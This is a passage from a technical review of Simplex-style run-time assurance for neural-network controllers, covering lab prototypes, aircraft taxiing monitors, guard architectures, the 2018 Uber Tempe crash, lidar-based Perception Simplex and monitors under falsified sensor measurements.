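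The trusted side can also help the network avoid the boundary. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the trusted side sends limited information to the complex controller so that the fallback acts less often. This does not weaken the safety argument, because the monitor still checks every command, whether or not the network uses the information.

An early warning can also come from an untrusted source. Biondi and colleagues propose a look-ahead simulator that runs a copy of the network on a model of the plant and requests a switch to the fallback if it predicts trouble. The simulator sits in the untrusted domain because it needs the network. The monitor still detects any danger the simulator misses, and a false alarm only reduces performance, since the fallback takes over from a state in which it can keep the plant safe. Engineers can also use test results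 to set thresholds for early warnings, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes. These thresholds can be imperfect as long as they never make the fallback act later than the recoverable set requires.

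## What has been built and measured

The safety argument for Simplex depends on a correct monitor and sound isolation, so engineers testing a complete system should try to break both. They can test the monitor by making the network issue dangerous commands, and the isolation by attacking the trusted domain from the network's side. They should also run the network without a monitor to see how many accidents the monitor prevents, and run the fallback alone to see whether the network is worth having.

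No system described here has passed all of these tests:

| System | Test of the monitor | Test of the isolation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pendulum | Pushes | Timing only | None |
| Corridor rover | Wall, thrown box, doubled speed | Timing only | None |
| Neural Simplex (simulated rover and artificial pancreas) | 10,000 runs of each | None | The network before and after retraining |
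| Taxiing aircraft | Deliberately badly trained networks | None | The same kind of network without monitors |

### A pendulum on a turning arm

Nesti and colleagues' first prototype controls a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely at its end. The controller has to keep the pole upright by moving the arm. The state x consists of the angles of the arm and the pole, and their rates of change.

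The network takes these four numbers and outputs a motor command u. It has one layer of 128 hidden units and one output unit, with 769 adjustable weights and constants in total. The researchers trained it in simulation with an evolutionary algorithm. In each generation, the algorithm kept the better half of 50 networks and varied them to produce the next generation. A network scored 1 − 0.1|u| for each 4-millisecond step. A trial ended after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the pole leaned more than 20 degrees or the arm drifted more than 45 degrees.

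The fallback is a conventional linear controller. For the monitor, the researchers approximated the fallback's recoverable set by an ellipsoid, the states with xᵀPx < 1. The fallback takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1, and the network resumes only when the value has fallen below 0.1. The condition for resuming is strict, since the ellipsoid xᵀPx < 0.1 is 32% as wide as the outer one in every direction and, in four dimensions, has only 1% of the volume.

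In the published example, a push disturbs the pole and the network's response drives it towards instability. The monitor switches to the fallback, which brings the pole back, and the network then resumes control. The paper gives no count of pushes or recoveries. It also acknowledges that balancing a pendulum does not require a neural network, so the experiment demonstrates the switching but no benefit from the network.

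The monitor checks the present state but not the state at the next step, the same mistake that let the car in the previous section hit the obstacle. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next state. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set, and they report that the problem never occurred in their experiments.

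The size of the ellipsoid is a fairly good reason not to predict the next state. The researchers sampled its boundary in simulation, varied the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the fallback failed. Lack of computing time is a less convincing reason. With a linear model of the pendulum, predicting the next state takes 20 multiplications, the same number as computing xᵀPx, which took less than 0.4 microseconds. A more accurate prediction would take longer, but the monitor runs only once every 2 milliseconds.

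The control task runs every 4,000 microseconds. Over 10,000 samples, the end-to-end delay, including the network's computation and the communication between the domains, ranged from 289 to 3,976 microseconds, so the slowest sample finished 24 microseconds before the deadline. The longest times for the trusted domain's own steps, such as reading the sensors and choosing a controller, add up to only 13 microseconds, so nearly all of the delay came from other steps.

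At one sample per period, 10,000 samples cover 40 seconds of control. By the rule of three from the section on testing, a record with no missed deadlines supports a miss rate of at most 3 in 10,000, or 270 misses an hour. A missed deadline should be harmless here, because the monitor also checks whether the network's output is fresh. But the paper reports no trial in which the researchers deliberately delayed Linux to see whether the fallback took over.

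### A rover in a corridor

The second prototype is a small wheeled rover that drives along a corridor about 20 metres long and two metres wide, with one right turn and one left turn. Its trusted domain reduces the lidar data to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. The network takes these distances and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. It has two hidden layers of 100 units each and about 10,700 parameters. The rover uses its camera only to recognise a QR code at the end of the course.

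The monitor is a safety envelope with three zones, defined by the distances to the front and sides. The trusted domain limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the next. In the innermost zone it stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can resume. The researchers chose the limits by experiment because the wheels slip on the corridor floor, which would have made a braking formula unreliable.

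To check the zones, the researchers replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s and sent the rover towards a wall or an obstacle. It stopped without a collision. This is a good test of the monitor because it doesn't depend on the network producing safe commands.

Nesti and colleagues did not test the side zones this way. They made them smaller to avoid many needless stops in a narrow corridor. They justify this partly by the network's last layer, which limits its speed output to between −1 and 1 m/s. But this makes the safety argument rely on the network, and an intruder who controls Linux can remove the limit. Nobody has shown that the side zones are large enough without it.

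In normal runs the rover reached the QR code without a safety stop. The speed limits had no effect, because the network never commanded more than 1 m/s. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. At 1 m/s the rover travels up to 10 centimetres in that time, and it needs further distance to brake.

To simulate an attack, the researchers let an outside user multiply the network's speed output by a factor, which they set to 2. This raised the maximum speed output to 2 m/s. The rover weaved down the corridor and repeatedly entered the outermost zone, and briefly the second, where the trusted domain reduced its speed. It still reached the end without a safety stop. The researchers suggest that it weaved because the network's training had not included such high speeds, which would make this a small example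 of distribution shift.

The attack tests whether the monitor can handle one kind of bad command, but it hardly tests isolation, because the "intruder" used an input that the researchers had built into the network's program. They acknowledge that this might not be a proper cyberattack. A test of isolation would have given the intruder full control of Linux and let him try to write to the trusted domain's memory, take over the motors, or slow the monitor by flooding the memory bus.

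To measure communication between the domains, the researchers sent a 64-byte message from one to the other and back 10,000 times. More than 99% of the round trips took 10 microseconds or less, but up to 100 may have taken longer, and safety depends on the slowest. A trip a thousand times slower, at 10 milliseconds, would use only a tenth of the rover's 100-millisecond cycle, but it would last two and a half of the pendulum's control periods. In a separate measurement of 3,000 rover cycles, including the network's computation, every cycle met its deadline.

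The rover's trusted domain itself ran Linux and needed two processor cores, while the pendulum's needed one. Nesti and colleagues report that ROS 2, the robotics software in the rover's trusted domain, sometimes behaved unexpectedly, probably because its code is so intricate, and that they needed several attempts to get fast communication between the domains right.

The 2026 journal version has the same measurements as the 2025 preprint. It adds that the researchers recorded no false alarms or missed dangers on the rover, but does not report how many runs they made. A stray lidar reading close to the rover would cause a needless stop. The rover would miss an obstacle only if the lidar placed it too far away. The researchers consider this likely only if the sensor is faulty or under attack, so they recommend a separate monitor for sensor faults.

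The journal version also discloses that the three authors affiliated with the hypervisor's maker hold shares or stock in the company and that two of them sit on its board. These interests are a reason to want an independent test of the hypervisor. A new table compares the design with earlier ones and lists earlier Simplex designs for AI, including Neural Simplex, as not handling AI faults. That seems an unfair description of Neural Simplex, which detects bad commands from a network, switches to a fallback and then tries to correct the network.

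### Retraining the network while the fallback drives

In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues wanted to reduce how often the fallback has to act. In the original Simplex design, an advanced controller that made a dangerous mistake stayed off until somebody re-enabled it. In Neural Simplex, the network keeps computing commands while the fallback is in control, but the actuators do not receive them. A program simulates what each command would have done and gives the network a large penalty if the plant would have left the recoverable set. The network then returns to service with adjusted weights.

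Their main example is a simulated rover that must reach a target among 12 round obstacles. It has 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes that slow it by 1.6 m/s². The fallback brakes to a stop, turns to a safe direction and moves off again. The monitor simulates the network's command for one step of 0.1 seconds and rejects it unless the nearest obstacle would then be at least

0.2 + v²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.01 metres

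away. The 0.2 metres is a required clearance, and the 0.01 allows for parts of an obstacle that stick out between two sensors. At top speed the rover needs 0.41 metres. The network resumes only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which prevents rapid switching.

In 10,000 runs from random starting points, the fallback had to take over in 456, and it was in control for about 71,000 steps in total. The network received one update at each of those steps. Phan and colleagues then ran the network by itself from 1,000 starting points, ending a run as soon as the monitor would have intervened:

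| Updates during operation | Monitor would have intervened | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

An average run lasted about 14 seconds, so the first network would have needed the fallback about 26 times per hour of driving and the last about twice. Continuing the original training for three million more samples helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations in which the network had just made a mistake. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the improvement may be smaller where they are arranged differently.

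The second example is an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and decides how much insulin to inject. A controller cannot take insulin back after injecting too much, so the fallback turns off the pump. The monitor must act before the insulin already in the body can push glucose below 4 mmol/L. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback had to take over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs, but in none of the remaining 9,600. By the rule of three, those 9,600 runs support a rate of at most about 3 interventions in 10,000 runs.

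The guarantee covers only the lower limit of the safe glucose range. Glucose should also stay below 11 mmol/L, but the monitor checks only for low values, and turning off the pump cannot lower high ones. Putting low glucose first is sensible if it is the more urgent danger, but a network that never injected enough insulin would pass every check.

In a further experiment on a simulated pendulum, the researchers trained some networks behind a guard that replaced every unrecoverable command with one from the fallback, and used the replacement as the training example. When tested without the guard, these networks issued an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks penalized for their own unrecoverable commands issued none in 1,000 runs of 500 steps. A guard can therefore keep a network's mistakes out of its training, and the network may perform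 much worse than expected if an engineer later relaxes the guard.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes a later version whose network, after initial training, can keep learning from the fallback's actions during operation. Its developers prefer this method because it avoids the computation needed to simulate what the network would have done. Retraining during operation makes earlier tests of the network out of date, but the safety of a Simplex system does not depend on those tests.

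These experiments provide little evidence about the monitor's reliability in the physical world. The monitor predicted the rover's motion with the same equations that the simulator used to move it, so its predictions could hardly be wrong. The setup also had no separate computer or hypervisor to test. The results are best read as evidence that a network can learn to rely on its fallback less often.

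### An aircraft that steers by camera

Aircraft taxiing is a test case with a larger perception network. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline of the runway or taxiway, and a conventional controller steers accordingly. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network for this task with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable numbers, about 2,600 times as many as the pendulum network has.

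Collins Aerospace added monitors to Deep Taxi, an experimental Boeing system. As explained by Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, the monitors estimate the distance from the centreline in three independent ways:

1. The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's velocity as measured by satellite navigation. It is the preferred source.
2. The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It replaces GPS if GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
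3. The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate. The system uses it only when the other two are unavailable.

The order reflects how quickly the errors grow. A constant error of 0.05 m/s in the measured velocity puts the estimated position off by 1.5 metres after 30 seconds. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration puts it off by 4.5 metres in the same time, and that error quadruples each time the duration doubles. Fog or worn paint could cause errors in the vision monitor and the network at the same time, but would not affect the other two monitors.

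The trusted software uses the chosen estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop if it braked now, then commands normal speed, slow or halt. A stopped aircraft blocks a runway that other aircraft need, so the designers wanted to avoid unnecessary stops. Slowing down helps because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network more time to recover. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. Its output helps determine when the aircraft may return to normal speed, while the three position monitors still guard against leaving the runway.

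The team tested this with networks they had deliberately trained poorly. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer shows the first case with and without the monitors. With the monitors, the system slowed or stopped the aircraft before it left the safe area.

This is the most useful comparison of the four because it shows what the monitors change when the network fails. But it consists of a few demonstrations, with no count of runs, needless stops or failures. The team also used formal specifications to generate the software that selects a monitor and chooses the speed, with proofs of correctness. The proofs strengthen the case for trusting that software, but the demonstrations did not include an attack on the computer or test whether the network's software could delay the monitors.

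*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how another team tested and improved the network in Boeing's taxiing system. The team used a flight simulator to search for conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. They then retrained the network on what they had found, which removed several kinds of failure and improved its steering overall.

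The two projects complement each other. A network that fails less often makes the aircraft halt less often, and the monitors handle failures that the search did not find. But the monitors work only because an aircraft's distance from the centreline can be calculated without a neural network. Cofer asks whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network.

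### Aircraft in flight, and cars on the road

Aerospace engineers usually call a monitor with a fallback "run-time assurance". The F-16 fighter has had a conventional version for years. If the pilot is about to fly into the ground, perhaps after losing consciousness, the system takes over, pulls the aircraft up and returns control. It works regardless of why the aircraft is heading for the ground, so in principle it could guard against a neural network's errors in the same way. Its service record is evidence that the monitor and fallback work, but not that isolation does, because a human pilot cannot corrupt the computer's memory.

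Learned pilots have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 also known as VISTA. Human safety pilots on board could take over, so a flight without an accident does not show that automatic protection would have been enough. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes how such protection might work for a learned autopilot that flies in formation. In this design, conventional software prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. The engineers began with a systematic search for hazards, which is valuable because a monitor can enforce only the limits that somebody has thought to specify. Their constraints include staying out of the jet wash behind the leading aircraft. This work analyzes the design but does not measure how well it performs.

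Two other projects flew guarded networks. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used small drones to stand in for a spacecraft that inspects another one in orbit. Drones expose the controllers to real disturbances, but they must counteract gravity to stay up and can land, so the dynamics and possible fallbacks differ from those in orbit. After their work on taxiing, Cofer and colleagues used run-time assurance in a flight test of a network that avoids other aircraft. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites this test.

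Some production cars of 2026 pair an end-to-end driving network with a conventional safety stack. Crash rates for these cars will reflect the combined system, not the network alone. To judge what each part contributes, a manufacturer would have to record every time the safety stack overrode the network and work out, probably in simulation, what would have happened without the override. Even a complete record would not test the network's isolation, because ordinary driving may never include a serious attack on the network's computer.

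## When the monitor itself depends on a neural network to see

A braking monitor compares the distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance the car needs to stop. The laboratory rover's monitor could take the obstacle distance directly from a lidar, because the rover had to stop for anything solid in its corridor. In open traffic, a monitor also needs data on whether a pedestrian has stepped into the road and which way she is walking, and usually only a neural network can provide it. If the network leaves her out of the state estimate, the monitor lets the command through and the car hits her, even though the isolation, the monitor and the fallback controller all work as designed.

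A proof about the monitor does not remove this problem, because the safety argument for Simplex depends on the measured state. If that state comes from a neural network, the designers are relying on the network for safety, even if they claim otherwise.

### Assured and unassured guards

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of knowledge that a guard needs to check a network's commands. The *domain model* describes how things move, including braking distances, tyre friction and human reaction times. The *local model* describes the vehicle's current surroundings, such as the road layout and the positions of other road users. Engineers can write a domain model for collision avoidance by hand and check it against physics. The vehicle has to build the local model from its sensors while it drives, usually with machine learning.

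A system is *assuredly guarded* if conventional methods can assure its guards and the guards use no machine learning, either to perceive the world or choose an action. The unmanned aircraft confined to a block of airspace is an example, because its guard needs only the aircraft's position and a boundary the designers drew. Many robots can work inside a similar "virtual cage".

A self-driving car is usually *unassuredly guarded*. Engineers may have proved that its guard never approves a command that would make the car hit an object in its local model. But nobody can show that the local model misses pedestrians rarely enough to meet the car's required failure rate.

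### Eight arrangements of perception and guards

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures. The table keeps their numbers but groups the designs by what checks the commands:

| No. | Learned perception | Check on the commands | Can engineers assure the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One system | None | No |
| 3 | One system | Guard that uses the same local model | No |
| 5 | Two diverse systems, two local models | Guard that uses the second local model | No |
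| 6 | Two diverse systems, one combined local model | Guard that uses the combined model | Weakly |
| 2 | One system | Conventional backup guard | Yes, for the hazards the backup covers |
| 4 | One system | Backup, plus the guard from 3 | As for 2 |
| 7 | Two diverse systems, one combined local model | Backup, plus the guard from 6 | As for 2 |
| 8 | As for 7 | Several backups with a selector, plus the guard from 6 | As for 2, if the selector is assured |

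A guard that shares the driving system's local model can catch bad decisions and stop the car from hitting any object the perception network has reported, but it can't catch the network's own errors. Bloomfield and Rushby criticize several published safety layers for this limitation, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (a set of rules for avoiding dangerous situations) and REDriver (which checks planned paths against Chinese traffic law).

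Giving the guard its own neural network for perception helps when that network detects a pedestrian the first one missed. But neither local model is assured, so Bloomfield and Rushby rate this design no higher than one with a shared model. They allow weak assurance if the two networks contribute to a single model.

The whole system can be assured only if it has a conventional backup, and the other guards mainly keep that backup from acting too often. Suppose the driving network classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup detects an unclassified obstruction and brakes hard at the last moment. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, suggest adding a learned safety system that would treat the object as a possible hazard earlier and change lanes. If the safety system misses the object, the backup still brakes, so the safety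 system needs only modest reliability. Similarly, in nuclear power stations, a control system runs the plant and a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, but the safety claim relies on the shutdown system.

These layers can interfere with each other. A safe manoeuvre may still trigger the backup, so the driving system has to predict this and choose a different manoeuvre. Designers therefore have to develop the layers together while keeping them different enough that they do not all fail in the same scene.

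### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under automated control killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed how the software had classified her and where it had expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
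| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the Uber car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Uber car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Uber car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Without those positions, it could not detect that the woman was moving across the road, so it treated her as stationary. Once it had classified an object as a vehicle or bicycle for a few tenths of a second, it predicted that the object would follow its lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it continually classified them as a pedestrian,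 and it never classified her as one.

The pedestrian was in the local model, and the software tracked her until the impact, but it predicted her path wrongly. A guard that shared the model would have found no conflict between her predicted path and the car's until about 1.5 seconds before the impact. This happened even though the car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Bloomfield and Rushby blame the "flickering" classification on the priority scheme that combined the sensors' results.

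Uber had also limited the car's emergency braking. When the software detected a need for emergency braking, it suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard, because Uber was concerned about false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software only slowed the car gradually and sounded an alert. The Volvo's factory-installed systems for avoiding pedestrians were inactive during automated driving. Uber relied on the human operator to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

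The speeds in the NTSB report allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if a simple independent check had braked for any solid object in the car's lane, whatever its class. The check could have acted 1.5 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 28 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 19.6 m/s. The Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². With the braking delays from the European rules in the first section, it needed about 26 metres to stop, so it would have stopped just short of her. If the check had acted at 1.2 seconds, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph. These margins are thin and assume instant detection, but they suggest that an emergency brake that ignores classification could have prevented the collision or reduced its speed.

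Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Even if this is true, the engineers already knew about this accident, so the result is little evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual object.

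### Checks without learning

Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar candidate for a conventional backup. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can assure it strongly for a narrow task, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph, using a simple sensor like radar and a model of the vehicle's dynamics. But the American Automobile Association found that current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections. Some of these systems also use machine learning to perceive obstacles, so they would need their own guards.

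A last-second guard can only brake or swerve, which makes choosing a response simpler. It arguably does not need to determine how the danger arose, but it still has to detect the car coming from the side.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a lidar check with an explicit detection guarantee. The check only has to find which parts of the road are blocked, because a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. It can also ignore anything completely hidden behind a detected obstacle, because the car has to avoid the nearer one first. The check needs a strict limit on how much it overestimates distances, because an overestimate can cause a collision, while an underestimate only reduces performance.

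The check uses an existing algorithm, Depth Clustering, which separates obstacles from the ground by geometry. A lidar sends out a vertical fan of laser beams. For each pair of neighbouring beams, the algorithm calculates the slope of the line between the two points they hit. The slope is 0° on flat ground and 90° on a vertical surface. If it changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

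Two beams on a vertical obstacle are therefore always enough. Let α be the slope between the last point on the ground and the first point on the obstacle. The slope goes from 0° to α and then to 90°, so it changes first by α and then by 90° − α. At least one of these changes is 45° or more. A beam that points downwards at an angle ξ from a lidar at height H reaches an obstacle at distance D at the height

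h = H − D · tan ξ,

so engineers can calculate how tall the obstacle must be for two beams to hit it. For the lidar used in Waymo's public driving data, the minimum detectable height was below half a metre throughout the sensor's 75-metre range.

The car must also be slow enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If it brakes at a, the processing delay is L and the available stopping distance is D, the speed limit is

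v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, for a simulated car with a coarser lidar and an obstacle 0.75 metres high. This implies that detection was certain only within about 21 metres, although the lidar had a range of 100 metres. The calculation assumes a delay of only 0.01 seconds, but the worst measured processing times add up to 0.048 seconds, and real brakes also need time to act. With both delays included, using the European figures for the brakes, the limit falls to about 56 km/h.

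The team tested detection on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's data, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had detected those too. In 153 cases the label was too large or misplaced, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split a vehicle into several boxes. Many of the 7,565 are the same obstacle in successive frames. Even if all were independent, they would only support a claim that the miss rate is at most 4 in 10,000, so the guarantee depends much more on the geometry than on this test.

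In simulation, the researchers deleted a vehicle in the car's path from the driving network's output. At speeds below the limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the start. Above the limit, there were more collisions than with immediate braking.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it requires the laser beams to return to the lidar. Highly reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent this, as can an attack that feeds the lidar false signals. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In dense fog, the simulated lidar's range would fall from 100 metres to 1 metre, too short for its beams to reach the ground. The algorithm needs a point on the ground before the obstacle, so the guarantee would no longer hold. The proof also doesn't cover the later steps of Depth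 Clustering, which remove false alarms and draw boundaries around obstacles.

Perception Simplex would probably not have prevented the Uber crash, although Bansal and colleagues cite the crash among their reasons for the design. The check brakes only for an obstacle that the driving network has failed to report. Uber's software detected an object at the pedestrian's position but predicted its path wrongly, so the check would have counted her as detected and not braked. This restriction is deliberate, because hitting a deer that the network has detected may be better than a more serious collision with another vehicle, and the check has no way to compare the two. But it also means that the check does not guard against prediction errors.

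### Separate sensors and diverse networks

If a lidar check covers too few hazards, designers can add a second learned perception system with different sensors, training data or internal structure. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that such combinations are generally more reliable than a single system, but they are skeptical that anyone can show by how much for a particular combination.

Two networks that each miss a pedestrian in one scene in 10,000 would both miss her in only one in 10⁸ if their failures were independent, but scenes differ in difficulty. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the two networks fail in a given scene. Even if neither network's failure affects the other's, the probability that both fail in a randomly chosen scene is

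mean(q₁q₂) = mean(q₁) · mean(q₂) + cov(q₁, q₂),

where cov, the covariance, is positive if the same scenes tend to be difficult for both. Multiplying 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻⁴ leaves this term out.

Assuming that two networks fail independently can greatly underestimate how often both fail. Suppose one scene in 5,000 is so difficult that each network independently fails in it half the time, and neither fails in any other scene. Each network then has a failure rate of 10⁻⁴. Both fail in a quarter of the difficult scenes, so the joint failure rate is 1 in 20,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the second network therefore only halves the failure rate, whereas it would divide the rate by 10,000 if failures were independent across all scenes.

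Different training data may not help much if the scene itself is the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the car's wheels, as in the Cruise accident. Different sensors are more promising because they can have difficulty with different scenes. Darkness impairs a camera but not a lidar, so the covariance of their failure rates across scenes might be small or even negative. If it is negative, they would fail together less often than independent systems. Fog, however, can impair both.

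Measuring the joint failure rate directly would avoid the assumption, but by the rule of three, supporting a rate of 10⁻⁸ takes 3 × 10⁸ random scenes without a joint failure. Testing a million random scenes is feasible, and if none produced a joint failure, the result would support a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 30 times better than one network alone. This could be enough for a safety system that only has to reduce how often the backup acts.

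Diversity also increases false alarms if either of two systems can make the car brake, because the car then brakes for the false alarms of both. If both must agree, the car won't brake for a pedestrian whom one of them misses. Combining their results into one local model requires rules for disagreements, and such rules can create new errors, as they did in the Uber crash.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour a different way to combine sensors, called *predictive processing*. The system uses its local model to predict the next sensor readings and investigates when a prediction fails. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears, the system might infer that an undetected white truck is blocking the view of it, and slow down or change lanes. Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence in this approach and would still add a conventional backup.

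### Restricting where the system operates

Engineers can also limit the conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, called its *operational design domain*. Uber's test cars could drive themselves only on mapped routes and at no more than 45 mph, and they could not do so in heavy rain or snow. Uber set no restriction on lighting, and the crash happened at night.

Restrictions help most when they match what an assured guard can do. In Perception Simplex, for example, engineers can derive the speed limit from the lidar, the brakes and the smallest obstacle that matters. The Uber car was travelling at 72 km/h, above the 64 km/h limit calculated for the simulated car. Applying such a limit in fog, however, requires an estimate of how far the lidar can currently detect obstacles, and an overestimate would invalidate the guarantee.

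The last of the eight architectures divides driving into narrower "micro" domains, each with its own backup guard. In traffic, the guard might combine radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it might use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead and reduce speed earlier. Each guard should cause fewer false alarms because it acts only in the conditions it was designed for.

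A selector has to recognise those conditions and choose the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to need machine learning, but consider its task simple enough that testing and careful training may provide adequate assurance. Telling a highway from a city street is easier than finding every pedestrian. But this design still relies partly on a neural network for safety, and a wrong selection could disable the one guard that would have detected the danger.

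### Falsified measurements

So far, the errors in the monitor's information have been accidental, but an attacker can also cause them. An adversarial pattern can make a neural network miss a pedestrian in a camera image, and an attacker may also falsify the readings of simpler sensors. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) asks when a monitor can still do its job if an attacker controls some of its measurements. The preprint concerns learned software that manages mobile phone networks, where the monitor relies partly on reports from handsets that an attacker may own.

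Suppose an attacker can put any values into q measurement channels, and the monitor does not know which ones. The monitor should keep the plant safe but let the network stay in control as long as the plant is well inside the safe region. Al-Eryani proves that this is possible if and only if, after any 2q channels are removed, the remaining channels determine the plant's state.

A car with two distance sensors, one of which an attacker may control, illustrates the factor of two. Suppose one sensor reads 10 metres and the other 50. Either the obstacle is 10 metres away and the second sensor is wrong, or it is 50 metres away and the first is wrong. Both cases produce the same readings, so no calculation can tell them apart. With a third sensor, the two the attacker does not control agree, and a majority vote rejects the false reading. For q = 1, removing any two of three sensors leaves one,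 which still determines the distance, but removing two of two leaves none.

When the condition fails, the monitor can still favor safety by assuming the worst state consistent with the readings. In a simulation where the state had to stay below 1, it reached 52.9 when the monitor used the attacker's preferred explanation of the readings. When the monitor assumed the worst case, it switched to the fallback in time and the state peaked at 0.58. But this lets the attacker trigger the fallback at will, which in a car would mean hard braking on a clear motorway.

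Two findings favour the architectural approach. First, a monitor needs only the part of the state that determines safety, so it may tolerate more false channels than the basic condition suggests. Second, trusted measurements help even more. In the example network of six cells, adding a third trusted counter let the monitor tolerate false values in all six handset channels, because the trusted counters determined the state by themselves. This supports giving the trusted domain its own simple sensors. By contrast, Al-Eryani shows that a monitor that reads only messages from the software it supervises cannot tolerate any false channels. A car's guard is in much the same position if its only source is the driving network's list of objects.

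The theorem assumes a plant with known linear equations, noise-free measurements, a monitor that reacts instantly, and an attacker who always controls the same channels. It also assumes that the untrusted controller can drive the plant into the unsafe state that the false readings hide. With noise, the condition is still necessary, but meeting it no longer makes safety certain. The calculation is sensitive to modelling errors. When Al-Eryani fitted the plant model to data with an error of 0.14%, the computed number of tolerable false channels rose from one to three, though the true number was still one.

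No monitor can tell a safe situation from an unsafe one if both produce identical readings, so the impossibility half of the result applies to aircraft and cars as well as radio networks. The guarantee is harder to transfer. It fits plants with a fixed set of measured quantities, such as an aircraft with several position sensors. It fits a street less well, because pedestrians come and go and a single printed pattern can corrupt a camera's whole interpretation of the scene. The numbers of tolerable channels come from one small simulated network, and designers would have to recalculate them for any other plant.

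## How the approaches are combined, and what certification rules accept

Verification, testing and containment support different claims and fail for different reasons:

| Approach | What the claim is about | When engineers gather the evidence | What they must trust | What defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification of the network | Its output for every input in a stated set | Before use | The verifier, the specification, the match between the verified function and the one that runs | Real inputs outside the set, or a property that does not imply safety |
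| Testing of the network | Which failures it has, or how often it fails in the tested conditions | Before use and in service | The judgement of each result, the match between tests and real use | Rare situations, changed conditions, retraining |
| Containment | The plant's safety, whatever the network commands | Proofs and tests before use, then a check at every control step | Monitor, fallback, isolation, sensors, plant model | A danger the monitor cannot detect, a wrong plant model, a breach of the isolation |

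A problem that defeats one approach may not affect another. Retraining the network means old test results may no longer hold, but it does not affect a proof about the fallback controller. Containment is unreliable if the plant model is wrong, but a few braking tests on a wet road may reveal the error.

### Dividing the work

In a combined design, most of the proofs concern the monitor and the fallback. Engineers also test the physical system to check the braking distances and delays that the proofs assume.

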